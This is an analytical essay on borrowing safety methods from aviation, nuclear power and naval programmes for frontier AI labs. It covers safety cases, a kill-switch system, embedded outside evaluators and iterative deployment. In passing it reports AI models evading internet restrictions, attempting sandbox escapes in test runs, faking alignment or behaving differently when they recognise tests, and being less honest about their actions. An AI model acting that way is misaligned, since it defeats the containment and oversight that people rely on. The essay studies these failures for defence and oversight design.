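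A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. It starts with a claim, for example that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. That claim might depend on two others, that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would catch it if it did. Each of these needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing that the whole project feels unsafe.

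*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI accepted this for frontier training. But it warned that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI models than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

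In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi outlines the guidelines. On the technical side, they include alignment, containment, monitoring and checks for models that recognise a test. They also call for approval by senior leaders, plans for pausing or reversing a run, and an investigation after each misalignment incident. Dissents take the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. An objector like Maya could use one to record her doubts before a run begins. But if staff write pre-mortems only because the form requires it, Nemeth's experiments on devil's advocates suggest that they will change few minds.

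All three approvers are senior, and two lead research. The third, the head of safety, has reported to the research organisation since July. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, lets engineers outside the management chain that controls budget and schedule decide on exceptions. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That last change would matter because people tend to treat a near miss as a success.

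*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which an AI agent generates output. Going from an aspiration to a routine requirement in six weeks is impressive, unless the documents are less rigorous than their name suggests. Outsiders would have to read some of them to judge.

Aviation shows how a safety case can fail when it is treated as a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft's safety case did not identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety case is meant to put the burden of proof on those who claim a system is safe, but it does so only if someone is willing to reject it.

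### Who could stop the September run

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing, because doing so is nearly always safe. Mistakenly stopping an AI training run also does little lasting damage. The company loses time and money, but it can usually restart from a saved copy.

OpenAI's August rule follows the same logic. Under it, teams should pause work if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. In September, monitoring flagged a research model that had got past its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

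If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about two hours too long. Staff knew about the problem and could have stopped the run manually, and the published account doesn't mention anyone arguing that it should continue. Most likely, nobody was sure they were allowed to stop it. When people expect a machine to make a decision, they can take its failure to act as a sign that nothing is wrong. The August rule also gave the job to the safety, security and research teams without naming a person, so each team could reasonably wait for another.

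OpenAI announced Control Room, its new system for stopping research jobs, on 9 November. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. Once a researcher or a monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room refuses every further request, though the job's own code may keep running. The cutoff can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier authorisations to cope with the volume of requests.

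Control Room's design borrows a good principle from older industries. If the system itself breaks down, it rejects all requests, much as a train's air brakes come on when the pressure fails. It also doesn't rely on code that researchers frequently change. This should make an automatic stop more reliable than the one that failed in September.

The kill switch helps less when a person is unsure whether to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to intervene. The September delay was more than 250 times as long, and a faster switch would not have removed the confusion. To address the confusion, OpenAI could name one person on each shift who must decide, let any employee who sees an alert stop the run in the meantime, and promise not to punish mistaken stops.

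CIOL adds that the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. A record with no false alarms would be worrying because it would suggest that staff wait until they are certain before calling a stop.

### Inspectors inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the industry's peer reviewers visit as well. When Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October 2026, it chose banking as its model, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks to find problems before they affect the public.

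Under the agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The agreement is much more open than OpenAI's later one with Apollo Research, which discourages unapproved conversations.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator must meet. The evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It must also be independent of the company, see how models were trained and how their safeguards work, and be free to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly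 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's staff cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could hide something important, because a change in design can make a model's reasoning harder to read. The researchers dismissed by OpenAI had been trying to prevent this. METR's staff might notice that they could no longer follow a model's reasoning but be unable to find out why.

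Other evaluators get less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews could matter a great deal to an employee whose manager has dismissed a warning.

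An agreement like this still falls short of nuclear inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a company may prefer not to renew a harsh evaluator's contract. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' advice. There is also a lot for six people to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with large banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because those banks have teams of examiners and decades of examined procedures. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none.

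The largest difference is in what outside reviewers can do after a bad report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Millstone's reactors shut until the plant's managers changed how they treated employees who raised safety concerns. A critical report from METR can embarrass Anthropic, but METR has no power to keep a model from customers.

### Why the comparison might fail

Airlines and nuclear plants have long operating records, while an AI company may replace a model within weeks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after the first Astra model. A long record is particularly important for measuring rare failures. To be 95% confident that something goes wrong less than once in a million runs, testers need about three million independent runs without a failure.

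AI companies have one advantage here, because they can repeat a test far more cheaply than anyone can repeat a flight or a reactor's year of operation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. A fault that common has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs. But testers may learn little about real use, even from millions of runs, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test or if the tests never include the dangerous situation.

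Fast change also makes old evidence unreliable. A submarine stays much the same between overhauls, so its certificate remains meaningful. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was less honest about its actions than the model it was supposed to replace. OpenAI plans to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it expects to release a stronger model within a month. For a company that releases models monthly, that exception could apply most of the time. The new model would get its own report, but people might still be using the old one.

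Engineers in other industries have also made the mistake of relying on evidence from a different version of a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued that the flight-control software on its 737 MAX was acceptable because a similar system had worked on a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways. Frequent changes to a system are therefore a reason to require new evidence for each version, as a good safety case would, rather than to abandon safety cases.

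People also disagree about what would count as an AI accident, whereas a plane crash is easy to identify. Even OpenAI's own policies set two different thresholds for the gravest harms. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

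Supporters of borrowing safety methods from other industries disagree about which accidents to prevent. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and want safety science to address present harms, such as a healthcare model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Many safety staff at frontier companies worry most about losing control of much more powerful systems. Both groups could use the same methods, but an auditor who doesn't know which accident a safeguard is meant to prevent can't judge whether it is good enough.

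Outside regulation is weaker too. No American agency has to license a frontier model before a company trains or releases it, so a company usually approves its own safety case. Some good practices, including the nuclear industry's peer reviews, began without a regulator's order, but the nuclear companies knew that a regulator could shut their plants. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. This may be a closer parallel to the nuclear industry's peer reviews, but it will have to work without the threat of a shutdown that made those reviews effective.

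Unlike the electricity companies that set up peer review, an AI company that delays a model may lose business to rivals within days. A nuclear plant also can't relax its safety rules in response to weaker ones at another plant. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that this did not raise the overall level of risk.

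Companies can compete fiercely and still follow strict safety practices, as aircraft makers do. Aircraft makers all have to satisfy a certifier, so none of them can gain much by skipping a required test unless the certifier fails to notice. On 1 December OpenAI's leaders asked for common standards on these grounds, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. They said their pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage and that they hadn't known whether other developers met comparable standards. They proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning.

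### Copying the parts without the system

Kroll and colleagues answer all such objections by arguing that AI is less novel than its developers think. Their title combines a common measure of a model's accuracy with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. Car makers had blamed reckless drivers for crashes, but Nader argued that the cars' designers were also responsible. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that safety depends on how models, people, incentives and organisations interact. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended, so a model that passes its tests may still be part of a dangerous system.

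The paper supports learning from older industries but is sceptical about copying individual practices from them. It criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documentation that focus only on the model. Safety cases could become another such ritual if managers approve every one that staff submit.

A company can't create a safety culture by running a course or appointing a head of culture while it leaves launch dates and bonuses unchanged. Kroll and colleagues recommend changes that affect each other, such as senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and serious reviews after near misses. For example, critics won't last long without a senior ally, and a review will find little if everyone involved fears blame.

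This is persuasive as a description of past accidents, but it makes the advice hard to test. If a company adopts safety cases and still has an accident, a defender can always say that some other part of the system was missing. It is also discouraging for a safety team that can change only one thing this year. The September run suggests that a single change can help. Because the assumptions were written down, staff could see which assumption had failed, even though there was still confusion over who could stop the run.

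### Trial and error

David Robinson made the best-known case for comparing AI companies with aviation and nuclear power when he resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, he criticised the company's reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and fixing the faults that appear in use. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and cited the Hugging Face attack and the September run.

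Robinson thinks AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, which have enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson wants companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also thinks that before companies build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Aviation and nuclear power can't supply that science, because their engineers don't have to worry that equipment will behave safely only when it is being inspected.

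OpenAI said in a reply that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). It defended iterative deployment more fully in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It argued that powerful AI will arrive as a series of gradually improving systems, not in one sudden leap, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, while society has time to adapt.

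Some evidence supports this defence. OpenAI found failures in its long-running model only when its own staff began to use it, after earlier tests had missed them. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes, and Kroll and colleagues quote a saying that its checklists are "written in blood". Robinson argues that AI companies can use those lessons without repeating the accidents. He also says, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

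OpenAI has since moved towards Robinson's position in practice. In November it described several layers of protection, relying mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training and more on the model's alignment after release. Layers help most when they fail independently. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If a shared weakness also disables all of them once in 100 attempts, the total risk is about 11 times as high, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. This is Perrow's objection to redundancy, and it applies to AI companies as much as to nuclear plants.

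OpenAI could accept that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures and still defend it, provided that the failures stay small enough to correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each release had a 5% chance of a serious failure, and one such failure in 20 couldn't be undone, the chance of an irreversible failure would be about 3% over 12 releases and 22% over 100. Learning from each release could reduce these figures and new abilities could increase them, so the case for iterative deployment depends on whether learning lowers the risk faster than new abilities raise it.
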